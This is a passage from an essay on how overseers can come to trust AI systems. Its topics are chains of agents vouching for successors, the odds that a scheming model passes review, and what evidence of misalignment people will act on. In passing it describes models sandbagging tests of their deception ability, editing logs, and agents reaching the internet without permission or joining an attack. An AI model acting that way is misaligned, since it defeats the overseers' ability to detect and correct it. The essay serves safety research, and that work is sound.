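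Levy's objection is most convincing when applied to the public, who can only interpret the signs that reach them. A laboratory can create better signs by deciding what to record, where to keep the records and who reviews them. Levy recommends something similar. He notes that when societies grew too large for buyers to know their sellers, regulation and trade associations partly replaced personal reputation.

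A laboratory also needs different expertise from the kind Levy has in mind. To decide whether a model could have edited a log, an overseer has to understand computer security, but doesn't have to know whether the model's research is correct. Security is easier to test because the overseer can pay people to try to break in, though OpenAI's experience shows that it still isn't easy.

### Where trust in an AI system could start

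If checks can only extend trust, an overseer needs something to trust before using them. One candidate is a program small enough for people to understand completely, such as the core of a proof checker, but it can check only work that people can state formally. Another is a recording system that the producer can't reach, which is only as trustworthy as its security. A third is human reviewers whom the system hasn't influenced, but they are slow, and their judgement is flawed on the tasks that are hard to supervise.

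Overseers might also start with a model that is too weak to deceive them. Jan Leike proposed something like this in 2022, in *A minimal viable product for alignment*. People would build a system aligned enough to help align more capable ones, instead of solving the whole problem of alignment. In an online discussion of the proposal, one commenter was encouraged that language models showed no signs of deception, or even of the abilities it requires. Another replied that a competent deceiver would show none, so their absence proves little. Others expected models to deceive badly before they could deceive well, which would give people some warning.

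The two sides disagree less than it seems, because the strength of the evidence depends on how well the model can deceive. Suppose a clumsy deceiver gives itself away 90% of the time and an honest model never looks deceptive. If people find no signs of deception, the likelihood ratio in favour of honesty is 10. If a skilled deceiver gives itself away only 5% of the time, the ratio is about 1.05. So an overseer first has to find out how well the model can deceive, perhaps by telling it to deceive people and counting how often they notice. However, a model could deliberately do badly on this test to seem harmless.

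Bowkis and colleagues write that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch, because the models tend to state their intentions in their reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. That is a reason to choose the starting point soon, while deception is still clumsy enough for overseers to notice.

### When each model vouches for the next

Bowkis and colleagues describe a series of agents in which Agent 0 helps people assess Agent 1, Agent 1 helps them assess Agent 2, and so on. The hope is that each new agent will be only slightly more capable than the last, so that its predecessor can do the research needed to align it. The plan also requires that Agent 0 isn't scheming.

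Suppose the agents really start out sound, and that each time a sound agent does the assessing, there is a 5% chance that a scheming successor gets through. The chance that ten successors in a row are all sound is:

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

If the chance of failure at each step were 1%, this would rise to about 90%. The chain also cannot repair itself. Once a scheming agent gets through, it can vouch for any successor it likes, so its endorsement is no evidence about that successor. Locke noticed a milder version of this problem in hearsay, which he thought became weaker evidence each time another person passed it on.

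A check that doesn't rely on the previous agent would help. If it caught half the scheming successors that would otherwise get through, the chance that all ten successors are sound would rise from 60% to about 78%. It would also give the overseer another chance to catch a problem after one bad agent had slipped past.

Even without scheming, an agent may share its successor's blind spots. If it writes some of its successor's training data, it could also pass on its own faults through subliminal learning.

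A commenter on Leike's proposal used a counting argument to show how much a chain has to get right. Suppose 2²⁰⁰ possible research proposals would look promising to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are also correct. A system that picked a promising one at random would almost never pick a correct one, and choosing the most convincing wouldn't help. Another commenter objected that the same argument would imply that nearly all of human researchers' promising proposals are wrong, which they aren't. The objection seems right, and it shows why the producer matters. People trying to find the truth don't pick at random from everything that sounds convincing. For the chain to work, each agent has to be trying to find the truth too, and a reviewer can't tell whether it is from how convincing its work looks.

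The plan is safer if each agent supplies evidence that people can check. If Agent 4 finds a request that leads Agent 5 to do something plainly harmful, people can make the same request and see what happens, without trusting Agent 4. But if Agent 4 reports that it searched and found no such request, they have to trust that it searched properly and is telling the truth. The plan depends mostly on reports of this second kind, which can be much harder to check.

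### Evidence that people will act on

An overseer who has good evidence against a model may still have to persuade other people to act on it. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that people won't take strong action, such as withdrawing a model, unless the evidence ultimately includes behaviour that many can understand. Suppose a tool that reads a model's internal activity predicts that one of the model's actions will have terrible consequences, probably not by accident. Even if theory and experiments supported the tool well, Redwood Research doubts that people would respond strongly if they still couldn't see, after an explanation, how the action would cause harm.

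The essay allows that such a tool would have other uses. It could help investigators find a situation in which the model does something plainly bad, though people who search hard enough might make any model look bad. Employees could change how they use the model if they already trust the tool. A company could also commit in advance to act on the tool's results, perhaps through a binding contract that works as a bet between more worried and less worried people.

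The essay doesn't test this prediction about how people will react, and it may be too pessimistic. Juries convict people on DNA evidence that few jurors could explain, partly because the method has worked in cases where the answer was known. A tool for reading models might earn the same kind of trust. Redwood Research accepts that evidence from inside a model could be enough if it also predicted the model's behaviour well.

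If the argument is right, it also applies to most circumstantial evidence. A model may have learned from a faulty teacher, benefited from a false report or shared its weights with its reviewer, but none of these is a harmful act, and few companies would withdraw a profitable model for one of these reasons alone. An overseer needs much less evidence to decide not to rely on a particular piece of work, since the work usually only has to be redone or checked again.

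Records of process are an exception, because they show what a system did. The July transcripts and messages were often hard to follow, but some agents wrote in plain English that the attack on Hugging Face was unethical, and refused to join. OpenAI quarantined the internal model's weights and delayed its most advanced training runs. But behavioural evidence didn't lead to a strong response in May, when a team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. Redwood Research warns that even solid behavioural evidence may not be enough.

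Advance commitments can help here. OpenAI now expects staff who receive its most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under a rule like this, a company can stop an experiment for an afternoon on evidence too weak to persuade it to give up a model. Overseers could set similar rules for other circumstances. For example, they could refuse any result whose log has a gap, without having to show tampering.
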